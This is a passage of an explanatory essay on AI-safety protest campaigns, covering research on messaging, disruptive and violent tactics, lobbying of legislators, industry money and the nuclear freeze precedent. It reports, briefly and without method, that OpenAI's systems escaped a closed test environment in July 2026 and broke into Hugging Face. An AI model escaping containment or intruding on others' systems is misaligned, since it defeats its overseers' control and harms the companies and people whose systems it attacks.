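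The result is awkward for PauseAI and Stop AI, which campaign mainly about extinction, and it is consistent with the small size of their marches. But the lab measured what people did straight after reading about a harm, so we can't tell how many would still care a month later. The lab was also not a neutral observer of protest, since its founder, James Özden, had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and it planned to advise AI campaigners on their messages. Still, these ties gave it no obvious reason to understate the effect of reading about extinction, and the random assignment makes the comparison between harms fairly trustworthy.

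Safety campaigners can reply that they should argue what they believe. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone but talks only about water use is misleading the people she recruits, and they may feel used when they find out. There is also a practical reason, since a company can answer a complaint about water by cooling its data centres differently, and people who joined for that reason could be satisfied even though training continued. The demand for a pause makes most sense to people worried about what more capable systems could do.

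This is a good reason for the safety camp to be open about its main concern, but not every marcher has to share that concern. The February march in London brought the two camps together without anyone having to pretend to agree. The difficulty comes later, when the coalition has to decide which concession would be enough.

People may also respond differently to warnings of extinction after seeing an AI system do something alarming. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research firm Engagious was running focus groups on AI messages that summer, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first-round script, which cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe,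 convinced the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. In the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and participants stopped treating catastrophe as implausible scaremongering.

Focus groups are weaker evidence than a randomised test because they are small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Both findings could be true, since Engagious measured whether people found catastrophe plausible, while Social Change Lab measured whether they would do anything about it. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaign for regulation may therefore not need the argument about extinction, though a campaign for a pause probably does.

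Most participants in the focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack until the researchers described it, and many were then horrified.

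## How disruption and violence affect public support

Most people tell pollsters that AI development should slow down, but few do much about it, which gives small groups a reason to try disruption. In April 2023, the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a London march called "the Big One". It drew at least a hundred times as many people as the largest protest by Just Stop Oil, a group that blocked roads and interrupted sports matches. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that Just Stop Oil still got more newspaper coverage that month.

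Despite the coverage, only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. Activists also had less chance to explain themselves, as the share of articles quoting them roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, with reasonable accuracy.

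### What extreme tactics cost the protesters

The same disruptive act can win a movement attention and lose it sympathy. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff named this problem in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They ran six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. A protest counted as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

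In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, their dislike of the tactics also reduced their support for the movement's central cause. Their politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference, so support fell among sympathisers as well as opponents.

The last three experiments examined how this happens. Suppose a commuter who worries about AI is stuck behind protesters who have glued themselves to the road. She thinks it is immoral to treat people this way, so she feels less emotionally connected to the protesters, then stops identifying with them, and then supports them less. The experiments are good evidence that extreme tactics lower support, but weaker evidence for the order of these steps, because someone who already dislikes a movement may judge its tactics immoral for that reason.

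Some activists don't see a dilemma. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, found that self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win people over.

James Özden, the founder of Social Change Lab, objects that the experiments ignore differences in how much attention protests get. Every participant learns about the protest, however mild it is, but in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about a march. According to Özden's critique in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, an extreme protest could therefore win less support per viewer but more in total. This is possible only if the blockade gains more support than it loses among its viewers. If it loses more than it gains, a bigger audience makes the loss larger. The finding that extreme tactics do worse than mild ones is consistent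 with either possibility.

### When radicals help moderates

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate wing caused by its more extreme wing. Even an unpopular extreme group can help the moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, but it may also hurt them by making the whole movement look bad.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an animal rights group that held marches and teach-ins. Others read that the group blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, and doused streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and that its activists sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which demonstrated peacefully outside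 factory farms.

The extreme tactics lowered average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, but raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. The extremists lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. The second experiment, about climate groups, gave a similar result. When one group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, support for a moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2, apparently out of 100. People also became more willing to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions. The extreme tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause in either experiment.

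Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group wanted. A radical demand, such as an end to eating animals, didn't raise support for the moderates. It lowered support for the group that made it by nearly two points, about twice as much as extreme tactics did. If the same is true of AI protest, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may reduce its support more than its blockades do, and may do little to raise support for PauseAI. But the result may not apply to AI, because a ban on systems that nobody has built, unlike giving up meat, wouldn't change most people's daily lives.

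The experiments probably exaggerate the benefit to moderates. Participants read about one group straight after the other, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages a contrast between the two. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used invented newspaper articles and found a less consistent effect. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British experiment about sustainable food at a university, but in an American experiment about fracking it lowered support for the radicals instead.

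The best test on a real campaign is *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, 2024). In November 2022, Just Stop Oil members spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

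The increase is small, and the protest may not have caused it. A UN climate summit, COP27, took place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about climate groups of every kind. Social Change Lab replies that growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which coverage of the summit should also have raised. This is reasonable, but the lab admits that its survey may have sharpened the contrast by asking about the two groups together.

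### Protesters, moderates and the cause

In October 2022, soon after two Just Stop Oil members threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,031 American adults. They asked how actions such as blocking commuter traffic and damaging art affected people's support for efforts to address climate change. Patterson and Mann report in *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* that 46% said such actions lowered their support, 13% said the actions raised it, and 40% said the actions made no difference. Even among Democrats, more reported a fall in support (27%) than a rise (21%).

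In an experiment within the survey, half the participants answered the question about protests before saying whether they believed that fossil fuels endanger public health, and half answered in the opposite order. Being reminded of the protests made no significant difference to their beliefs about fossil fuels.

Neither result is strong evidence. People who say a protest lowered their support for climate action may only mean that they disliked the protest. The experiment was a weak test because many participants had probably already heard about the soup protest. Someone can also accept that fossil fuels are harmful and still become less supportive of climate policy.

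All these studies can be right, because they measure opinions of three different things: the disruptive protesters, the moderates and the cause.

| Study | Disruptive protesters | Moderates | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Less support | – | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Less support | More support | No change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | – | Slightly more support | No clear link to the protest |
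| Patterson and Mann | – | – | 46% reported less support; belief about fossil fuels unchanged |
| Berglund and colleagues | 16% favourable | – | Very little change in concern about climate change |

Someone can dislike protesters who block a road, think better of a group that stays on the pavement, and worry about climate change as much as before. The studies' only real disagreement is about support for the cause, which fell in most of the experiments in *The activist's dilemma* but not in the other studies.

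One possible reason is that participants in Simpson and colleagues' experiments also read about a moderate group, so those who disliked the extremists could still support the cause through the moderates. Another is that British adults had been hearing about climate change for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. During the group's first campaign, in April 2022, 56% of people opposed its protests and only 18% supported them, but Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* found no loss of support for climate policies. AI campaigners can't count on the same familiarity, because a blocked road might be the first many people hear of limits on AI training.

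People may also dislike a tactic and still expect it to work. In *By Any Means Necessary?*, Mclaren and Walker (2024) presented Black and white Americans with different protests against a police killing, from a simple march to the burning of an empty police headquarters. Both groups thought worse of the protesters when the protest was more disruptive. But learning of a protest, even a disruptive one, made white participants more confident that Black Lives Matter could bring about racial equality.

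### Violence and votes in the 1960s

The best evidence on how violent protest affects real elections comes from Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968 set off 137 violent protests that month, about 95% of them within a week. For his most convincing result, Wasow used that week's rainfall to estimate how the violence affected November's presidential election, just as the research on peaceful marches uses rain. In counties that were at least 90% white, the violence lowered the Democratic share of the vote by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. In placebo tests, neither rain in the days before the assassination nor rain later in April, when few protests took place, predicted how people voted.

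The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Wasow compared counties near a violent protest with other counties and did not use rainfall data, he estimated that the Democrats lost only 1.6 to 1.8 points. But the election was close enough for even a small loss to matter. Wasow simulated it 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming the violence had cost the Democrats about two points in the affected counties. Their candidate, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

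The study's evidence that non-violent protest helped the Democrats is much weaker than its evidence that violence hurt them. In mostly white counties within 100 miles of a non-violent protest, the Democratic vote share was about 1.6 points higher. Wasow had no rainfall test for this, because his data record few non-violent protests in April 1968. He instead compared how votes changed over time in similar counties, so people may have marched where opinion was already moving their way.

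Newspaper coverage may have been part of the reason. When protesters used violence, the *New York Times* published more and longer articles, closer to the front page. But reporters tended to describe violent protests as riots and non-violent ones, even those where police attacked the marchers, as a struggle for civil rights. The extra coverage was mostly about disorder, so violent protesters faced a harsher version of the activist's dilemma.

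Violence may not always backfire. Wasow cites research finding that the 1992 Los Angeles riots made voters more supportive of some liberal ballot measures on education. Enos, one of those researchers, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s are hard to compare with recent unrest because they were far more destructive and happened when racial tension was near its peak. Wasow also notes that fewer violent protests might have had a different effect or none, and a single attack on an executive's house is very different from 137 riots in a month.

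### Violence linked to campaigns against AI

The studies described here deal with climate change, animal rights, race and other causes. None measures how disruption or violence affects support for AI campaigners, so any lesson for AI depends on how similar AI campaigns are to these movements.

The first serious alarm came from inside Stop AI. In late 2025 Sam Kirchner, who had founded the group with Reichstadter, reportedly suggested during an internal dispute that it give up non-violence, and allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared days later. The group feared he might attack OpenAI and alerted the company and the police. That November, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to several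 OpenAI offices and "murder people". No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Five months later, in April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though one read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped posting after he got a firm "yes".

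Both groups condemned the attack, and Stop AI added that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that she had to alternate between that work and commenting on the attack, and that critics were smearing her group by linking it to the suspect. An attack can burden a campaign in these ways even if it changes nobody's mind about AI.

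In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, says that a radical flank can draw attention to an issue and help everyone working on it, but that violence can tarnish the whole movement. Leicht, the policy commentator, worries that a popular campaign would risk getting reasonable safety organisations associated with "perceived crackpot protesters".

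Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may benefit more from a radical flank if they openly distance themselves from it. PauseAI has done this. Elmore says she "kicked out" Kirchner and Reichstadter for wanting to break the law, before they founded Stop AI. But the public must also be able to tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, such as the climate movement, where the distinction is clear. Half of British adults said they supported Friends of the Earth, while PauseAI and Stop AI are small and recent, and their names are easy to confuse. In AI, a radical group therefore seems more likely to damage the moderates' reputation than to make them look better by comparison.

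### Whether talk of extinction encourages violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the campaigners' warnings are partly to blame. She told Goldman that when people such as Yudkowsky repeatedly warn that humanity is about to die out, nobody should be surprised if a follower turns to "extreme action". She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for an attack. Her argument has some force, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could conclude that hurting one of them is justified. That reasoning is a far more extreme version of Kaufmyn's necessity argument for chaining a door.

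Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing people who want to destroy technology by force with people who want regulation or a pause. He thinks ignoring such concerns is more dangerous than engaging with them. He cites the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, he says, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argues that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

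The two cases can't settle this dispute. Both men had contact with AI campaigns, but so have many people who never threatened anyone, and a person already drawn to violence may seek out a group that shares his fears. Altman and Amodei have also warned of catastrophe, so if such warnings cause violence, the companies' chief executives share some of the responsibility.

Weiss-Blatt's argument also doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. If they are, staying silent could lead to far more deaths than one attacker would cause. But campaigners can choose how to give the warning. Saying that AI could kill everyone and that governments must therefore stop it gives people something lawful to do next, unlike saying only that time has almost run out. Campaigners can also point out that violence would not stop AI development, because other companies would keep training models and the public might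 turn against the people trying to stop them.

### The dispute over direct action

PauseAI and Pull the Plug both reject violence but disagree about disruption. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, considers tactics such as gluing oneself to roads "extremely counterproductive", while members of Pull the Plug interrupt AI industry events.

Fournes is probably right that blocking roads would make his group less popular. Few Americans accept blocking traffic, and the experiments found that extreme tactics reliably reduced support for the protesters. It is less clear that roadblocks would set back the cause. Concern about climate change stayed almost the same over three years of Just Stop Oil protests. Support for banning new oil and gas licences fell for a while in 2023, but Berglund and colleagues attribute this mostly to the government's arguments about energy security, since hardly anyone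 knew the group wanted a ban.

His objection applies less well to Pull the Plug, which has mainly disrupted industry events. When its members interrupted the Nvidia dinner, they inconvenienced guests whom the group has little need to win over. Protesters who block a motorway inconvenience the public, whose support they need. Social Change Lab suspects that this explains a difference between two of Just Stop Oil's campaigns. The first, in April 2022, concentrated on oil depots and showed no sign of harming support for climate policy. After the M25 protest, there was a hint of harm among people who were already sceptical, but it was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore gives some reason to prefer industry targets, but does not prove that they are safe.

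Pull the Plug may also be better than Just Stop Oil at getting its message across. The woman who interrupted the London AI conference asked whether anyone had held a referendum, so people who watched the video heard her complaint. People who watched soup being thrown at a painting could not learn about oil licences from that alone.

Being unpopular would also hurt PauseAI more than Pull the Plug. PauseAI lobbies politicians, who may refuse to meet a group that their voters dislike, while Pull the Plug relies more on publicity. But the two groups can't keep their reputations entirely separate, because they worked together on the February march in London, and anyone who saw them there could reasonably assume that PauseAI doesn't object to interrupting dinners.

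## How protest reaches legislators

PauseAI avoids disruption partly because it wants politicians to meet its members. Leuschner (2024) notes that policy change is more likely when politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or take up the issue inside their own party. But politicians hear from many more groups than they have time for, so they must judge which ones represent enough voters to matter.

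### What a politician learns from a demonstration

Politicians who want to be re-elected need to know what voters think and how much they care. Polls are good at measuring voters' opinions but poor at measuring how much they care. A demonstration is evidence of how much the protesters care, because they gave up an afternoon to attend.

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters influence people in power by displaying four qualities, often shortened to WUNC:

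- Worthiness: they behave like respectable citizens who deserve a hearing, for example by marching calmly.
- Unity: they agree on what they want, and their chants and banners show it.
- Numbers: there are a lot of them.
- Commitment: they will bear costs for the cause and won't give up easily.

Tilly thought politicians treated protesters' displays as signs of a voting bloc that might reward or punish them. He used the word "displays" because protesters perform for an audience, so a crowd may be less united than it looks.

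*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested Tilly's idea on working politicians. In the spring of 2015, researchers visited 269 Belgian politicians in their offices, including 251 members of parliament and 12 ministers. This was 65% of those they had contacted, a high share for such busy people. Each politician watched two invented television reports, each about a minute long, on a march in Brussels for a quicker and more humane asylum procedure. The 32 versions of the report all introduced the marchers' demand in the same words, but the displays were strong in some and weak in others.

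After each clip, the politicians answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Wouters and Walgrave combined the answers into three scores: how important the politicians found the issue (salience), how much they agreed with the marchers, and whether they would act, for instance by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each strong display added.

| Display | Weak version | Strong version | Salience | Agreement | Intended action |
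|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows and arrests | Calm and peaceful | No clear effect | 0.38 | No clear effect |
| Unity | Some marched about asylum, others for peace in Syria | Everyone had the same demand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, with another planned | 0.18 (borderline) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

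These effects are small. A march that was strong on all four displays scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for one weak on all four. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. Wouters and Walgrave's model predicts a salience score of 9.4 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 3.0 for the least. But they found no sign that the displays worked better on sympathisers than on opponents, so a strong march may slightly sway even a hostile politician.

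The politicians knew the clips were fictional, and it is easier to say you would ask a parliamentary question than to ask one. The clips that varied the size of the crowd also varied whether it beat expectations, so we can't tell which impressed the politicians. On the other hand, asylum was a familiar and divisive subject in Belgium, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protest to have more effect on newer issues, where politicians have had less time to settle their views. Limits on AI training are a very new issue.

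### Why a costly protest may say more

Commitment had the weakest effect in the experiment, but planning another march is a mild form of commitment. LaGina Gause, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, argues that how hard it is for people to protest matters a great deal.

Suppose two groups in the same district hold identical marches. One has paid staff and members who can easily take the afternoon off, so it could march about almost anything. Members of the other lose wages they can barely spare, so they march only for causes they care strongly about. A legislator who wants to be re-elected learns more from the poorer group's march, because it shows that these voters may remember the issue at the next election.

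In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, Gause (2020) compared votes in Congress between 1991 and 1996 with protests over civil rights, civil liberties and minority issues reported in the *New York Times*. Legislators were more likely to support protesters' preferences than those of people who hadn't protested. They were also more likely to support protesters from low-income, minority and grassroots groups than protesters with more resources.

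This is weaker evidence of causation than the Belgian experiment, because groups may protest where legislators are already inclined to listen. A legislator's support may also achieve little. In UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, Gause herself warns that there is often a gap between wanting to address a problem and making a meaningful improvement, citing legislators who tried to change policing after the George Floyd protests.

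By Gause's reasoning, a legislator learns fairly little when a well-paid software engineer marches past OpenAI on a Saturday, and more when a teacher walks out on a Tuesday and loses a day's pay. Hunger strikes and jail are far greater sacrifices, but they show how strongly one person feels. A legislator also needs to know how many of her voters feel that way, which she could not learn from Reichstadter's 30 days without food.

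### How AI protests compare

AI marches do well on worthiness, since nearly all of them have been calm, but badly on numbers. The November 2026 march in San Francisco drew about 150 people, fewer than the 500 that represented a weak turnout in the Belgian experiment.

Unity is harder to judge. Outside OpenAI's office in October, KQED saw one sign that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The mix resembles the Belgian clip in which some marchers wanted a better asylum procedure and others wanted peace in Syria. Wouters and Walgrave chose peace in Syria as the added demand because no Belgian politician opposed it, but it still made the protest less persuasive. A legislator could therefore agree with every sign outside OpenAI and be less inclined to act than if the protesters had all made the same demand.

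Wouters and Walgrave also varied who marched, showing either asylum-seekers alone or asylum-seekers alongside Belgians and a wide range of associations, and found no significant difference. Mixed motives are usually defended as a way to broaden the coalition, but if the same holds for AI, a broad coalition helps mainly by bringing more people. The effects of unity and numbers were about the same size, so a coalition that blurred its demand but raised turnout from 500 to 5,000 would gain about as much as it lost. No AI coalition has yet brought 5,000 people to one march. Organisers could avoid the trade-off by inviting nurses, illustrators and climate campaigners to march behind a single demand, which may be why Irreplaceable put "Freeze AI Now" above everything else.

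### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's British branch had its clearest success with politicians when it asked for much less than a pause. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report publicly on the risks of their models and to say whether governments or other outsiders had helped test them. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a brief one 22 days later and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

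PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office, in what PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls its biggest protest yet. Its volunteers also emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Hassabis, which the group published on 29 August. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks DeepMind to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company calls it experimental
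- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- say which government agencies and independent testers are involved in testing each model, and when

Sixty parliamentarians had signed the letter when it came out, and the total later reached 63. They came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. Only 14 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650, and 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have little say over how Britain regulates AI companies.

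DeepMind denied breaking its promises, but its spokesperson told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and with outside testers including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google added that the institute had received the model only after its release. The company had not disclosed this before. It had earlier failed to answer a journalist who asked whether governments had tested the model, and according to PauseAI (2025), none of the technical reports it published between April and June named the testers or said whether governments were involved.

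So the campaign probably obtained part of its third request, for one model. DeepMind did not announce the timetable the signatories wanted, and the letter did not lead to any law. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but according to TIME, the government had since delayed its plans to regulate AI so that it could align more closely with the Trump administration. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for real regulation.

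As this episode shows, a modest demand suits this route because a Conservative and a Green can both sign a letter asking a company to keep its word, even if they disagree about the risk of human extinction. They would have found it much harder to sign one asking the company to stop developing frontier AI.

### Calls for a pause in Congress

On 10 August 2026, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause AI development immediately. He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would take appropriate action if they did not. IBTimes UK's *Keep Your Word* (2026) reports that he cited the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had each said in 2025 that they would halt development if a system reached a critical threshold and they lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023 but had since dropped it.

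Sanders repeated the call in his newsletter on 3 September, and on 23 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban any AI system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the bill would also pause work on the most powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. Companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

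The bill combines a permanent ban, which Stop AI wants, with a conditional pause like PauseAI's. Casar tried to reassure voters, saying "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won back Congress in November.

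Legislators who worry about AI but don't want a pause have other bills to support. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Each has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, which gives it a better chance of passing than Sanders's bill. The two bills help campaigners who want regulation, but they are a problem for those who want a pause, because a legislator can support one and tell anxious voters that she has acted on AI while companies keep training larger models.

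It is hard to tell how much protest contributed to any of this. Sanders had met safety campaigners at MIRI in February, but his newsletter focused on the Hugging Face attack in July. Other senators cited the attack too. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into it and that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Both could have learned of the attack without any protest. Campaigners may have had more influence on the proposed remedy than on senators' alarm about the attack, since Sanders asked for the pause they had been demanding for three years, while Hawley asked for documents.

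The walkout on 20 October came four weeks after Sanders and Casar's bill and two weeks before the midterm elections. The bill would already impose something close to the freeze the protesters wanted, so they didn't need to find a sponsor. No freeze followed before the election. In November, Africanews reported that Anthropic could expect tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress in 2027. Voters choose between parties for many reasons, so a Democratic majority is not evidence that the walkout worked. That majority can hold hearings and bring the bill to a vote, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

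### Money on the other side

AI companies also lobby politicians, and they can help to pay for elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million the previous year. Meta planned to spend about $65 million of its own on state elections. It also disclosed about $26 million of federal lobbying for 2025, much of it unrelated to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million.

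Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Several strong candidates were running, so he might have lost anyway. But legislators elsewhere can't be sure of that, and fear of attracting millions of dollars in hostile advertising may deter them from sponsoring similar laws.

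Some of the industry's money goes to supporters of regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. But Anthropic was still training frontier models, and the group was not campaigning to stop this training. The two funds disagree about how strictly to regulate companies that continue it, and campaigners for a pause have no comparable fund.

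Protest might still offset some of this money's influence. *Does citizen activism really affect the actions of elected officials?*, published in The Conversation, describes social scientists' research on whether activism can counter the effect of donations on legislators' votes. It concludes that citizens can make themselves heard "at least some of the time". Wouters and Walgrave cite research suggesting that politicians have most freedom to favour special interests on issues the public pays little attention to. A protest that gets voters to notice a bill therefore makes it riskier to side with a donor. Campaigners can do this without matching the donor's spending, but they have to hold the public's attention until the vote.

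### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for asking American legislators to stop a technological race is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, drafted its demand that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify. The demand was simple enough to fit on a ballot paper and didn't require America to disarm alone.

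On 12 June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament, thousands of times as many as any march against frontier AI has drawn. That autumn, ten states held referendums on a nuclear freeze, and voters approved it in all of them except Arizona. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 but passed one by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. By Tilly's standards, the campaign was about as strong a display as a democracy ever sees, because huge numbers of people backed a single demand.

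The campaign didn't win a freeze. The House's resolution urged the president to negotiate one but could not compel him to, and the Senate voted down a similar measure that October. Later in May, the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. Some members evidently found that they could satisfy campaigners with one vote and the Pentagon with another. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

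In 1987, however, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, thinks protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards negotiation and influenced Gorbachev too. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign began. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates his softer tone to January 1984 and attributes it largely to his fear of an accidental war, after a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders may have mistaken for preparations for an attack.

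These explanations are compatible. Reagan may have hated nuclear weapons all along and found it more useful to say so in an election year, when millions of voters had just supported a freeze. The dispute is about what he would have done without the campaign, and that can't be settled from archival records.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's move towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. These are rough guesses, because Harrison spent only a few hours on each historical case. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. Still, it makes sense that his figure for the treaties is lower, because they also needed Soviet agreement.

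### When a rival must also agree

Many AI campaigners now have the same difficulty. At the San Francisco march in November 2026, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told AFP that if Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does. He thinks only a treaty would be enough, Enikos reported. Opponents of restrictions use the same reasoning to argue that the United States shouldn't slow down at all.

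Sanders answers them with the nuclear precedent. He told the Associated Press that Reagan, an "arch-conservative", understood that he had to sit down with a communist and negotiate a treaty. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who says rivals can never agree, but it leaves out how the agreement came about. American protesters could put pressure on Reagan but had no electoral power over Soviet leaders, and the breakthrough came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted a deal for his own reasons. Protest in San Francisco could similarly make an American president more willing to negotiate, but it gives Xi little reason to agree. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons, while Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence.

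Verification may also be harder. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos. Large data centres are visible from above too, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Governments owned all the weapons, whereas AI inspectors would need access to private companies in both countries.

AI campaigners could still borrow the freeze campaign's demand for a mutual halt. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause American development whatever China does, which exposes it to the objection that China would overtake the United States. A resolution urging the president to negotiate a mutual pause would avoid that objection, and more legislators could safely vote for it. But Trump could ignore such a resolution, just as Reagan could ignore the one the House passed in 1983.

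## Pressure on AI companies from outside

Some campaigners press the companies directly instead of waiting for legislators. If they can't persuade a company's executives, they must make refusing harm the company more than agreeing would, or ask for something it can grant without giving up much.

### Why targets give in

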